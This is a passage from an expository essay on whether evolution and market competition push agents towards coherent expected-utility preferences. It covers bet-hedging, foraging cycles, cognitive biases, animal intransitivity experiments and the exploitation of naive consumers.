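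Grace admits that it isn't always clear what inside an agent counts as a preference. But people can say what they were trying to do, which is some evidence of what they prefer. Most of Tversky's students told him that people are and should be transitive, and some found it very hard to believe that their own choices had not been. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a hidden taste for the $5.00 gamble that depends on which gamble they turned down.

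An agent with unusual but consistent preferences faces no internal pressure to change them. In another of Grace's examples, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. But if it is buying for an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and it pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money, and the owner has a reason to change it. Redescribing an agent's preferences can show that they are consistent, but it gives other people no reason to leave the agent as it is.

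### Which violations are left

Neither reply explains cycles like those in Tversky's experiment. The people making these choices had no evident reason to treat the same gamble as two different outcomes, and Tversky cites evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to change their choices. The cycles also cost them little, since the widest gap in average payoff among his gambles was 37 cents.

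Preference reversals are also real incoherence, at least for most people. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed backed down once they understood the conflict, which suggests they weren't reversing because selling a bet is a different experience from choosing it. Framing effects are incoherent only where the wording carries no information, and laboratory studies that don't record what people inferred from the wording cannot show how often that is.

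The Allais pattern is the hardest to count as incoherence. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $1 million is plausibly worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. Suppose the utility of $1 million is 1, the utility of $5 million is 1.15, and regret at having passed up a sure million subtracts some amount r. Taking the certain million then maximises expected utility if 0.11 + 0.01r is more than 0.115. This holds when r is above 0.5, meaning the regret is more than half as bad as gaining $1 million is good. In that case both popular choices maximise expected utility, because the 10% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.115 and the 11% chance of $1 million has 0.11.

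That is a lot of regret, and not everyone who makes these choices need feel it. But Broome's limit allows regret to count, since it is reasonable to want to avoid it, and people who care about it would have no reason to change their choices after an explanation. The insistence that Grace noticed may be a sign that many of them are coherent by their own standards.

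## Does natural selection favour expected-utility maximisers?

Some human incoherence, such as the cycles in Tversky's experiment, is hard to explain away. It shows that natural selection pushes towards coherence only weakly, if at all. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants over many generations, not coherence as such. Biologists and economists have worked out when an expected-utility maximiser would leave the most descendants, and the answer depends largely on whether members of a population have good and bad luck separately or all at once.

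### When each animal has its own luck

Suppose an animal can live in one of two ways. The safe way reliably gives it 2.1 offspring on average, and the risky way gives it either 4 or 1 with equal probability. For simplicity, assume each animal reproduces alone, its offspring inherit its way of life, and the population is large.

Suppose each animal's luck is independent of its neighbours', as when a predator finds one and misses the next. In each generation, about half the risky animals have 4 offspring and half have 1, so the risky type multiplies by 2.5 and the safe type by 2.1. If the two types start equally common, there are nearly six risky animals for every safe one after ten generations.

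In these conditions the type with the highest expected number of offspring wins. An animal that maximises expected utility, with its number of offspring as the utility, therefore behaves exactly as selection favours. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) derives expected utility theory from selection in this way for an unchanging environment. Such an animal may still look cautious about food. If a second meal adds fewer offspring than the first, it will prefer one reliable meal a day to an even chance of two meals or none.

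Luck averages out only when there are many animals. The philosopher Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, reports an approximation by the biologist John Gillespie, in which independent luck lowers a type's fitness by the variance of its offspring number divided by the population size. The risky option has a variance of 2.25, so in a population of 100 the reduction is about 0.02 offspring, far too small to matter here.

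Robson (2001), in *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?*, adds a reason for an animal to have something like a utility function instead of a fixed list of behaviours. An animal in a new place does not know which food source is best. If its utility tracks its expected rate of producing offspring, a rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities will lead it to the best source whatever the odds are.

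### When every animal has the same luck

Now suppose the outcome depends on the weather, so that every risky animal has 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely. Over one good year and one bad year, the risky type multiplies by 4 × 1 = 4, which is a factor of 2 per generation (the square root of 4). The safe type multiplies by 2.1 each generation, or 4.41 over the two years, so it outgrows the risky type.

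The risky type still has more expected descendants, about 9,500 per starting animal after ten generations, compared with about 1,700 for the safe type. But most of that average comes from rare runs of luck. Ten good years in a row, which have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, produce over a million descendants, while five good years and five bad ones produce only 1,024. The chance that the risky line is ahead of the safe one is about 38% after ten generations, 24% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. An animal that maximised its expected offspring would take the risk every time, and its line's share of the population would almost certainly shrink towards zero.

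A type that sometimes takes the risk can outgrow one that always plays safe. If each member independently takes the risk with 40% probability, the type averages 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.86 offspring per member in a good year and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.66 in a bad year. Its growth per generation is the square root of 2.86 × 1.66, or about 2.18. After 100 generations with equal numbers of good and bad years, it outnumbers the safe type by about 40 to one.

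Biologists call this bet-hedging. It helps a type survive because no single year is bad for all of its members. Suppose animals nesting on a hill have offspring only in wet years, those nesting in a valley have them only in dry years, and 70% of years are wet. An animal maximising its own expected offspring would always nest on the hill, and a line of such animals would die out in the first dry year. If a fraction q of the line nests on the hill, its growth over seven wet years and three dry ones is proportional to q⁷(1 − q)³, which is largest when q is 0.7. The economists Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo proposed a model of this kind, and *To maximize or randomize?* presents it as a possible explanation for people's habit of matching their guesses to the odds.

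### Why hedging breaks the independence axiom

No expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer a mixture like the 40% one to both of its ingredients, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the ingredients' utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. Such a preference also violates independence, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third option in the same proportions. With shared luck, the safe option grows faster than the risky one, 2.1 to 2. If 60% of the safe option is mixed into each, the risky option becomes the 40% mixture and the safe option is unchanged. Independence requires the safe option to remain at least as good, but the mixture grows faster, so a preference that follows growth reverses.

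Robson found an even stranger conflict, which Okasha works through. Under one gamble, everyone in the population has 9 offspring or everyone has 1, at even odds. Under the other, each individual separately has an even chance of 8.5 or 1. Anyone who wanted offspring would choose the first, which has the same odds and a better prize. But selection favours the second, because a type that takes it grows by a factor of 4.75 per generation, while a type that takes the first grows by a factor of 3, the square root of 9 × 1.

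Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, survey research on how evolution shapes preferences. The philosophers Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, quote the two economists' general formula for what selection maximises when some luck is shared and some is not:

growth = Σₛ f(s) × log( Σₓ x × p(x|s) )

Here f(s) is the probability of each kind of year s, and p(x|s) is an individual's chance of having x offspring in such a year. The inner sum averages over luck that varies between individuals, and the outer sum averages over luck they share. For the 40% type, the formula gives ½ log 2.86 + ½ log 1.66, or log 2.18. Because the logarithm comes between the two sums, we cannot in general rewrite the formula as an expected utility, which is a single sum weighted by overall probabilities.

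Selection does favour an expected-utility maximiser if all luck is shared. The inner sum then has only one term, and the favoured animal's utility is the logarithm of its number of offspring. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn 2003) gives a proof that any population with other preferences will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility. Okasha objects that purely shared luck is a special case. The example of the two ways of life shows how easily this condition fails, even though the weather is the only external risk. A logarithmic maximiser always plays safe there, since log 2.1 is greater than ½ log 4 + ½ log 1. It loses to the 40% type, whose members toss separate coins and so bring independent luck back in.

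### Caring about one's share of the next generation

The economist Philip Curry, building on work by the biologist Alan Grafen, found a way to restore expected utility. As Okasha explains it, an individual's utility should be its number of offspring divided by the population average, not the number itself. Selection then always favours maximising the expected value of this ratio, whatever the mix of shared and separate luck.

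If the rest of the population takes the risk 40% of the time, it averages 2.86 offspring in good years and 1.66 in bad ones. An animal that plays safe has 2.1/2.86 = 0.73 times the average in a good year and 2.1/1.66 = 1.27 times in a bad one. An animal that takes the risk has 1.40 times the average in a good year and 0.60 times in a bad one. Both average 1.00 overall, so an animal that cares about its relative number of offspring is indifferent between them. It can toss a coin without strictly preferring to, which doesn't violate the independence axiom.

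The right choice depends on what everyone else is doing. If everyone else played safe, taking the risk would yield an expected 1.19 times the average, and if they all took the risk, playing safe would yield 1.31 times. Okasha thinks that keeping track of this is "probably outright impossible for most organisms". Selection may only have been able to produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about things that lead to them, such as food and sex. The best behaviour for such creatures violates the axioms. Okasha contrasts this with helping relatives, which selection also favours even at some disadvantage to oneself. Selection seems to have achieved that by making people care about their families, which is much easier to build in.

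Okasha therefore concludes that there is no definitive answer to whether evolution will tend to produce expected-utility maximisers, though he finds it quite plausible that it will produce creatures that violate the theory. In experiments, rats violate independence in roughly the way people do, which he takes as a sign of a common evolutionary origin. He also notes that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected offspring with distorted probabilities, which give too much weight to years that are bad for the whole population. In the example, a bad year would get a weight of 63% instead of 50%. Some theories that economists devised to describe people's actual choices have the same mathematical form.

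This is a resemblance, and Okasha says it is still open whether selection explains the particular violations found in people. The theory predicts, fairly specifically, that people should dislike shared risks more than separate ones and should like to hedge. It does not specifically predict the Allais pattern, in which the gambles come with no information about anybody else's luck. Nor does it lead to cyclic preferences, because growth rates are numbers, and if one type grows faster than a second and the second grows faster than a third, the first grows faster than the third.

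### Cycles that bring in more food

An animal that gets as much food as it can may nevertheless choose in a cycle, if the options in front of it are a clue to what will be available later. The Bristol researchers John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed this in 2014 with a model of a foraging animal. Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per unit of time |
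|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

The animal cannot take one item while it is eating another. A and C disappear almost at once, so it has only one chance at them. B stays for as long as the animal wants it, but only if it was there at the beginning. The animal tries to get as much energy as possible over 20 units of time.

- Between A and B it takes B, because it can eat B four times for 32 units of energy, and A gives 20.
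- Between B and C it takes C, because it can eat C once and then B twice, for 34.
- Between A and C it takes A, because after C there would be nothing left to eat, and C alone gives 18.

Natural selection can favour an animal that prefers food C to B, B to A and A to C. Such an animal takes A when only A and C are available, but takes C when B is available too. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this requires only that current options give some indication of future ones and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. A small property developer who renovates one house at a time is in a similar position, and may choose between two houses differently when a third is for sale.

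Houston, McNamara and their colleague M. D. Steer had found in 2007 that intransitivity can also arise from changes in the animal's own condition. An animal that has only poor feeding places will be hungrier than one with a rich place nearby, and hungry animals accept more danger for the same food. An animal's ranking of two places can therefore depend on which places have been available to it, and its choices from three pairs of places can form a loop.

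In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis objects that there is "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in the 2014 result, because there were never only three options. Huneman and Martens make the objection precise by listing the outcomes the animal can end up with, in units of energy: C followed by nothing (18), A (20), B four times (32), or C followed by B twice (34). The animal ranks these four outcomes consistently and always takes the best one available. This redescription also passes the test Broome proposed to stop people from explaining away any inconsistency by redescribing the options, since 34 units of energy are plainly better than 18. On this reading, the forager is an energy maximiser, and selection did favour a kind of coherence.

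But the forager is coherent only where its clue is reliable. Suppose an experimenter puts all three foods in a cage and removes the other two after the animal chooses one. If the animal still treats the sight of B as a sign that more B will come, it will take C and get 18 units when it could have had 20. Given only A and B, it will take B and get 8. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who has seen a slime mould make inconsistent choices about food, suggested to Nature News that some apparent irrationality arises because experimenters offer animals several options together, while animals evolved to encounter them one at a time. Selection can thus produce a rule that maximises something in the animal's usual surroundings but leads to inconsistent choices elsewhere.

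Nobody has shown that this is why animals choose inconsistently, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. In one experiment, hummingbirds preferred the flowers with the steadiest nectar when they had two kinds to choose from, but the kind with intermediate steadiness when they had three. By contrast, *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked females from a varied set of inbred lines in a consistent order, and that their choices let them have more offspring. Another team saw the worm *C. elegans* violate transitivity, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces this to options interfering with each other inside single sensory neurons. That looks more like a limit of the worm's nervous system than a useful foraging strategy.

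The 2014 model also has little bearing on the human cycles. As *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out, the model produces violations only when options may be unavailable later. A student choosing between gambles printed on cards has no reason to treat one card's presence as evidence about the next.

### Preferences that work as commitments

Animals and people also compete with each other, and an individual that wants something other than offspring can then end up having more of them. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) summarises the models economists have used to study this since the 1990s. In these models, individuals inherit their preferences, their preferences determine their actions, and their actions determine how many offspring they have.

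Suppose two hunters have a carcass worth 10 units of food. One proposes a division, and the other can accept it or spoil the meat so that neither eats. A hunter who cares only about food will accept 1 unit, since 1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this will offer 1. But if everyone knows that a hunter would rather go hungry than take less than half, that hunter gets 5. The hunter would lose food by acting on this angry preference, but rarely has to, because others can see it.

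Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version of this in 2007. When people can see each other's preferences, evolution can settle only on efficient behaviour, meaning that no other common way of behaving would give the population more offspring. When preferences are hidden, they have no value as commitments, so a stable outcome must be one in which nobody could have more offspring by acting differently on their own.

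Such preferences can be faked. A hunter who seems ready to reject unfair offers, but would actually accept 1 unit, gets good offers and never has to spoil any meat. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* point out that selection will favour such mimics, so a model has to let both preferences and the signals of them evolve, after which "all bets are off".

Even if commitments of this kind are common, they are not examples of incoherence. Selection has changed the touchy hunter's utility to include pride, and a hunter with that utility can prefer half a carcass to nothing, and nothing to a tenth of a carcass, while still maximising expected utility.

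### Preferences that make the best of a limited brain

Natural selection can only work with imperfect nervous systems, and some economists think this distorts preferences in a predictable way. Suppose an animal can feel only ten levels of satisfaction and chooses between trees with anything from 0 to 1,000 fruits. If the levels are evenly spaced, each one covers 100 fruits, and the animal cannot tell a tree with 210 from a tree with 290. If nearly all the trees it meets have between 200 and 300 fruits, it will do better with all ten levels packed into that range. It will then feel the same maximum satisfaction from 400 fruits as from 900.

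This animal's preferences are distorted, but they may still be coherent. Suppose it maximises its expected satisfaction, and that 270 fruits feel like level 7, anything under 200 like level 0 and anything over 300 like level 10. It will take a certain 270 fruits over an even chance of 100 or 900, because level 7 beats the gamble's average of level 5, although the gamble has nearly twice as many fruits on average. Its preferences become incoherent when the scale adjusts. If the animal moves to a forest where most trees have 400 to 500 fruits and its ten levels move with it, the certain 270 feels like level 0, the gamble still averages level 5, and the animal reverses its choice. An adjustable scale makes it better at the decisions it faces most often, but makes its choices inconsistent between forests.

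In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled happiness in roughly this way, as a signal with a limited range that people can read only coarsely. They found that the best such signal measures success against a moving benchmark, such as what a person is used to or what their peers have. In Nick Netzer's 2009 model, feelings are most sensitive to the differences that matter in the choices people make most often. In both models the preferences are second-best. A creature that could perceive every difference would do better without them, but no such creature existed for selection to favour.

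A related model of brain noise predicts outright cycles, and its makers have tested it on people. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, propose that when people compare two options feature by feature, they partly discount whichever option is worse on the feature they are considering. Suppose three job candidates have scores on three qualities:

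| Candidate | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The candidates are equally good overall, but A beats B on two qualities out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If someone halves the lower score on each quality, A gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 and B gets 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. By the same method, B beats C and C beats A.

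In simulations, discarding information this way made choices more accurate, but only when the brain adds random noise of its own while adding up the totals. The better option usually wins more of the separate comparisons, so discounting the loser each time widens the gap between the totals and makes the noise less likely to put the worse option ahead.

To see whether people do this, the team showed volunteers pairs of bars in quick succession and paid them for saying which side had the taller bars on average. When the averages were equal, the volunteers chose the side that had won more of the separate comparisons 61% to 63% of the time. People whose choices suggested more late noise discounted more heavily. The effect remained when the bars were shown more slowly, so haste alone did not cause it.

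In another experiment, the bars stood for the qualities of job candidates, as in the table, and each person chose between the same pairs many times. Eleven of 21 people showed a statistically significant cycle, favouring each candidate over the next and the last over the first. Only three did by the stricter test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, which allows a person's ranking to change from moment to moment. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the stricter test misses real cycles when choices are noisy. Shifting tastes are also a less natural explanation here than in a choice between meeting places, because the participants were judging the heights of bars.

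The cycles did the participants no harm, because the candidates in them were equally good. Discounting can cause mistakes when the better option loses most of the separate comparisons but wins the rest by a wide margin, and participants in the first experiment made more mistakes in such cases. The idea that selection shaped the human brain to accept these mistakes for the sake of better decisions overall is a conjecture, since the experiments show only that people discount and that doing so would help a noisy brain. In the simulations, discounting helped only when there was late noise. Without that noise, the most accurate policy was to give every value its full weight, which would produce no cycles of this kind.

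## Why have cognitive biases survived?

A cognitive bias is a tendency to err repeatedly in one direction, or to let something irrelevant sway a choice. If biases are harmful and natural selection has left them in place, its push towards coherence must be weak or slow. But a bias may have survived because it helps, or because it is a side effect of a rule that helps, in which case there was no net harm for selection to remove.

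The three best-known explanations for why biases have survived are error management, ecological rationality and mismatch. According to the first two, biases, or the rules behind them, are useful. According to the third, biases are left over from conditions that no longer hold. Their survival would show that selection had failed to remove something harmful only if the third explanation is right.

### Mismatch: old rules in new surroundings

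The usual example of evolutionary mismatch is the taste for sugar. For most of human history, ripe fruit and honey were nourishing and hard to get, so people who sought out sweet food did well. Where every shop sells sweets, the same taste leads to rotten teeth and diabetes. Many biases might likewise come from rules that worked for hunter-gatherers but work badly when people deal with prices and contracts.

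Researchers have tested why biases survive most directly with the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although people who were given a free choice split about evenly. Preferences that depend on which object people are given first are hard to fit into a single ranking.

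*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment with 91 adults from the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania. The Hadza own little more than they can carry and share almost all their food. Tourists regularly visit the camps near one village but rarely reach the remote ones. The Hadza in the visited camps sell them bows and arrows. The researchers gave each person one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. They later did the same with two lighters. People in the remote camps swapped 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if ownership made no difference. People in the camps near the village swapped only 25% of the time.

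The gap is unlikely to have arisen because more possessive Hadza moved towards the tourists, since nearly all of them would have had to move and few people had friends or family on both sides of the lake. However, the sample covers only eight camps, and the gap is only marginally significant after controlling for distance from the village. Contact with outsiders also brought money, new goods and paid work together, so Apicella and colleagues could not tell which mattered.

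These results count against the idea that people everywhere inherit the endowment effect fully formed. They fit a mismatch explanation in which something about modern life triggers the effect, though nobody has identified the underlying rule or shown that it was once useful.

Experiments with capuchin monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours over 30 million years ago, suggest a much older origin. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchins to buy food from people with metal tokens. In one experiment, two traders each gave one or two pieces of apple with equal probability. One showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The five monkeys made 71% of their trades with the one who sometimes added a piece. When both traders always gave one piece but one first showed two, the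 monkeys chose the other trader 79% of the time. The researchers inferred that the monkeys, like people, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a pattern that psychologists call loss aversion and often use to explain the endowment effect.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) argued from their own experiments with monkeys and people that the monkeys were responding to differences in how long they had to wait for the food. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos, 2008) tested the endowment effect on the same five animals. The monkeys liked pieces of fruit and cereal equally when they bought them with tokens. When the researchers gave them fruit, they traded only 2% of it for cereal, and when they started with cereal, they traded 15% of it for fruit. Adding an oat to make up for the trouble of trading changed little. To test whether the monkeys disliked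 waiting, the researchers gave them almonds in their shells and offered shelled ones in exchange. Four monkeys kept nearly all of theirs, although shelled almonds are quicker to eat, and the fifth traded every one.

Apicella and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile these results with their own. Trading in a laboratory may bring out the bias in monkeys, just as contact with markets may in people. If so, ancestral life rarely provoked the bias, and selection had little chance to remove it. Alternatively, the bias may be ancient, and the Hadza's habit of sharing may suppress it. In that case, it has lasted for over 30 million years, which would be strong evidence that selection against it was weak if it reduced fitness.

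The monkey experiments suggest that these biases did little harm, because ownership and framing decided the monkeys' choices only when the options were about equally good. The same capuchins traded 93% of their fruit when the researchers offered a marshmallow-filled treat that they liked much better. In 87% of trades, they also chose a trader who showed two pieces of apple and gave one or two over a trader who always gave one, although the first trader took a piece away half the time.

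### Error management: when one mistake costs more than another

One kind of mistake is often more harmful than another. An animal that ignores a snake rustling in the grass may die, while one that jumps away when the rustle is only wind loses a little energy. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss argued in 2000 that selection should therefore favour rules that lead to the less harmful mistake more often, an idea they called error management theory. Haselton and Daniel Nettle later applied it to many other biases, including excessive optimism.

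Suppose the chance that a rustle is a snake is p, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Staying put costs pM on average, and jumping costs (1 − p)F. Jumping is better whenever pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the threshold for jumping is a 1/101 chance of a snake, or just under 1%. Suppose that 2% of rustles are snakes and the animal cannot tell which. If it ignores 1,000 rustles, it makes 20 mistakes, which do 2,000 units of harm. If it jumps at all of them, it makes 980 mistakes, which do 980 units of harm. Jumping every time therefore leads to 49 times as many mistakes but less than half the harm.

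This behaviour is coherent, because the animal weighs costs by their probabilities, as the walker in the first section did when deciding whether to take an umbrella. It can correctly believe that the chance of a snake is 2% and still jump every time. Error management can therefore explain a lot of behaviour that looks biased without showing that anyone violates the axioms.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that the argument does not explain false beliefs. An animal that jumps because it wrongly thinks the chance of a snake is 60% does no better than one that knows it is 2%, and it will do worse when the stakes change. Suppose jumping away means abandoning food worth 30. The threshold for jumping rises to 30/130, or 23%, so the accurate animal stays and loses an average of 2 to snakes, while the other leaves and loses an average of 29.4 in food. An inflated belief would be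 the best option only if the brain could not adjust its threshold to the stakes.

The best-known test concerns courtship. Haselton and Buss reasoned that missing a willing partner hurt ancestral men's chances of reproducing more than being rejected did, so men should overestimate women's sexual interest. In 2012, Carin Perilloux, Judith Easton and Buss had students talk briefly with several strangers of the opposite sex, and the men did overestimate the women's interest. But in a 2020 study of speed-dating, Anthony Lee and colleagues found that people tend to project their own interest onto others. Men were more interested on average, which could explain why they overestimated interest more than women did. Selection might have favoured projection because it led men to make the less harmful mistake, but people might also project for unrelated reasons.

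### Ecological rationality: when ignoring information helps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the traditional ideal of rational choice as an agent with complete information, perfect foresight and the ability to solve difficult optimisation problems. Real agents have to estimate things from a few examples. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argue that a simple rule suited to its surroundings can then do better than a complicated one. They call this fit ecological rationality.

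Statisticians explain how this can happen by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias here is the amount by which a method's estimates are off on average. Variance is how much the estimates change from one sample to another. Complicated methods can fit many patterns, so they tend to have low bias, but they also fit accidents in the sample, which gives them high variance.

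Suppose a forager in a new valley wants to know how many fruits its trees hold on average. The true average is 50, with a standard deviation of 10 between trees. If the forager counts four trees and takes the average, the estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance, 10²/4 = 25. A lazier forager assumes the average is 47, as it was in the last valley. That guess has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is only 9. The guess is better until the first forager has counted 12 trees, when the variance of the estimate falls to 8.3, and after 100 trees the variance is 1.

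In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best on 20 real data sets. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two cities had more people. Take-the-best checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides using the first clue that distinguishes the two. For cities, one clue might be whether the city has a team in the top football league. They compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data from the same sources, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

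Ignoring information is not necessarily best. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best and ordinary regression can be seen as two ends of a range of methods. In their simulations, a method between the two, which gave less weight to uncertain clues without ignoring them, always did better than either. The advantage of simple rules also tends to shrink with more data. Take-the-best was a good rule for someone with few examples and little time, but there were better ones for anyone who could do the calculations.

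Some simple rules lead to incoherent choices. Ignoring differences too small to judge reliably is often sensible and saves effort, but it produced the cycles in Tversky's experiment. If selection favoured such a rule because it usually works well, the cycles are a side effect. Selection could have removed them only by producing a better rule that human brains could carry out.

### Are other animals more coherent?

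Human inconsistency may be partly a result of human intelligence. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich for the claim that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and can care about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. For example, a person may want a cigarette and also wish not to want one, a conflict that a pigeon probably never has. Bales suggests that the pressure to make AI more intelligent could therefore make it more exploitable, though he calls this argument "handwavey".

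Some evidence supports Stanovich's claim. According to Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, the economist John Kagel and his colleagues found that rats and pigeons mostly obeyed expected utility theory when choosing between gambles, with some systematic deviations. In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes a 2007 experiment in which chimpanzees accepted almost any share of food another chimpanzee offered, while people commonly reject unfair shares. But a person who rejects an unfair share, like the proud hunter, may still be coherent.

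Tests on animals are also often easier to pass. In one test, apple became cheaper and the researchers reduced three capuchins' tokens to compensate. All three bought at least as much apple as before, as consistent buyers should. But a monkey choosing at random could also have passed, and one of the three spent half of its tokens on apple both before and after the change, as an inattentive monkey would. Researchers can't give pigeons the disease problem, in which the wording changed people's choices, so pigeons have fewer opportunities to be inconsistent.

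Animals have often chosen inconsistently when researchers gave them harder choices. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) gave bees and jays two options and then added a third, less attractive one. Both species shifted their preference towards whichever original option was more similar to the third. The jays chose that option more often than they had when there were only two, which cannot happen if each option has a fixed value and the animal picks the best one. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002) reports similar behaviour in seven birds.

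An experiment with twelve wild gray jays in Ontario closely resembled Tversky's in design. The birds could hop 28 cm into a wire tube for one raisin, 42 cm for two or 56 cm for three, and going further in presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. A bird with transitive preferences would then have preferred one raisin to three, but none clearly did, and three of the birds chose three raisins over one about two-thirds of the time.

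Some other animals have at least partly passed tests of coherent choice. Bateson (2002) found no overall violation of transitivity in starlings, although adding a third option changed how strongly they preferred their favourite. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports a mixed result, with the choices of twelve bees fitting a model in which each flower has a fixed value. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports that capuchins learned which foods cost more but, unlike people, did not come to like those foods better.

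Zilhão concludes that humans are not exceptional, and that maximising reproductive success does not imply consistent choice in any species. Experiments support the claim about reproductive success better than the claim about humans, because nobody has tested people and a range of animals in the same way. But honeybees also make intransitive choices, so human intelligence is unlikely to be the main cause of them.

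### Are these explanations made up after the fact?

Researchers can make almost any bias look useful by imagining a past in which it would have helped. Zilhão notes that biologists who find an animal consistently choosing one strategy may infer, circularly, that this strategy maximises its reproductive success. Apicella and colleagues write that economists have proposed many evolutionary explanations of biases but seldom tested them.

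The biologist who ran the jay experiment also built a model in which birds that gather food as fast as they can, but sometimes make mistakes, would choose intransitively. He picked the model's numbers to resemble his experiment. The model shows only that the jays' choices could be adaptive, and he was careful not to claim that they were.

An explanation deserves more confidence if it predicts something its inventors did not already know. Ecological rationality does fairly well here, because researchers tested take-the-best on data it had not been fitted to. The results are evidence that such rules work, though not that people have them because of selection. Error management predicts that a bias should shrink or reverse when the difference in how bad the two possible mistakes are does, which can be tested by changing the consequences of each mistake. The claim that the endowment effect is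 universal also made a risky prediction, which failed in the remote Hadza camps.

Doubting these explanations does not make human incoherence better evidence that selection is weak. The view that a bias is a harmful leftover is also a claim about the past, and it needs evidence that the bias left people with fewer descendants. None of these experiments measured that. The capuchins got the same amount of food on average from both traders, so they lost none by preferring the one who added apple.

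## Why do competitive markets keep exploiting biased consumers?

Unlike the capuchins, people who make predictable mistakes about gyms, insurance and subscriptions lose measurable amounts of money. Exploitation means profiting from someone else's predictable mistakes. A money pump is a narrow case of it, and most real exploitation is simpler, such as charging a fee that the buyer didn't think to ask about.

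Many economists have expected competition to stop sellers from exploiting biased consumers, because a rival can point out the exploitation, offer a fairer deal and win their business. Whether this happens affects what we can infer from human incoherence. Competition partly protects people from losing money through their mistakes, which also removes some of the reason to stop making them. But the protection is incomplete, so people have also been losing money without becoming coherent.

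### Why an honest rival gains nothing by teaching

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain how exploitation can survive competition even when advertising is free. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and the hotel charges $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing. Half the guests are naive. They compare hotels by room price, don't think about the extras until they arrive, and then pay the $20. The other half know about the extras and make other arrangements beforehand, which takes effort they would pay $5 to avoid.

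A hotel that charged $100 for the room would make an average profit of $10 per guest from the extras. Rivals would undercut it until the price fell to $90 and the profit was gone. A naive guest then pays $110 in total, while an informed guest pays $90 and spends $5 worth of effort, for a total of $95.

Now an honest hotel opens next door, charges $100 with free extras, and advertises what its competitors are doing. A naive guest who sees the advertisement could save $10 by moving, but would save $15 by staying and avoiding the extras, so they stay. Guests who miss the advertisement stay too, because they see a $90 room and a $100 room. The advertisement therefore wins the honest hotel no customers. The other hotel has no reason to teach its guests either, since it makes $10 on each naive guest and would lose $10 on each one who learned to avoid the extras. Gabaix and Laibson call this the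 curse of debiasing, where debiasing means teaching someone to avoid a mistake.

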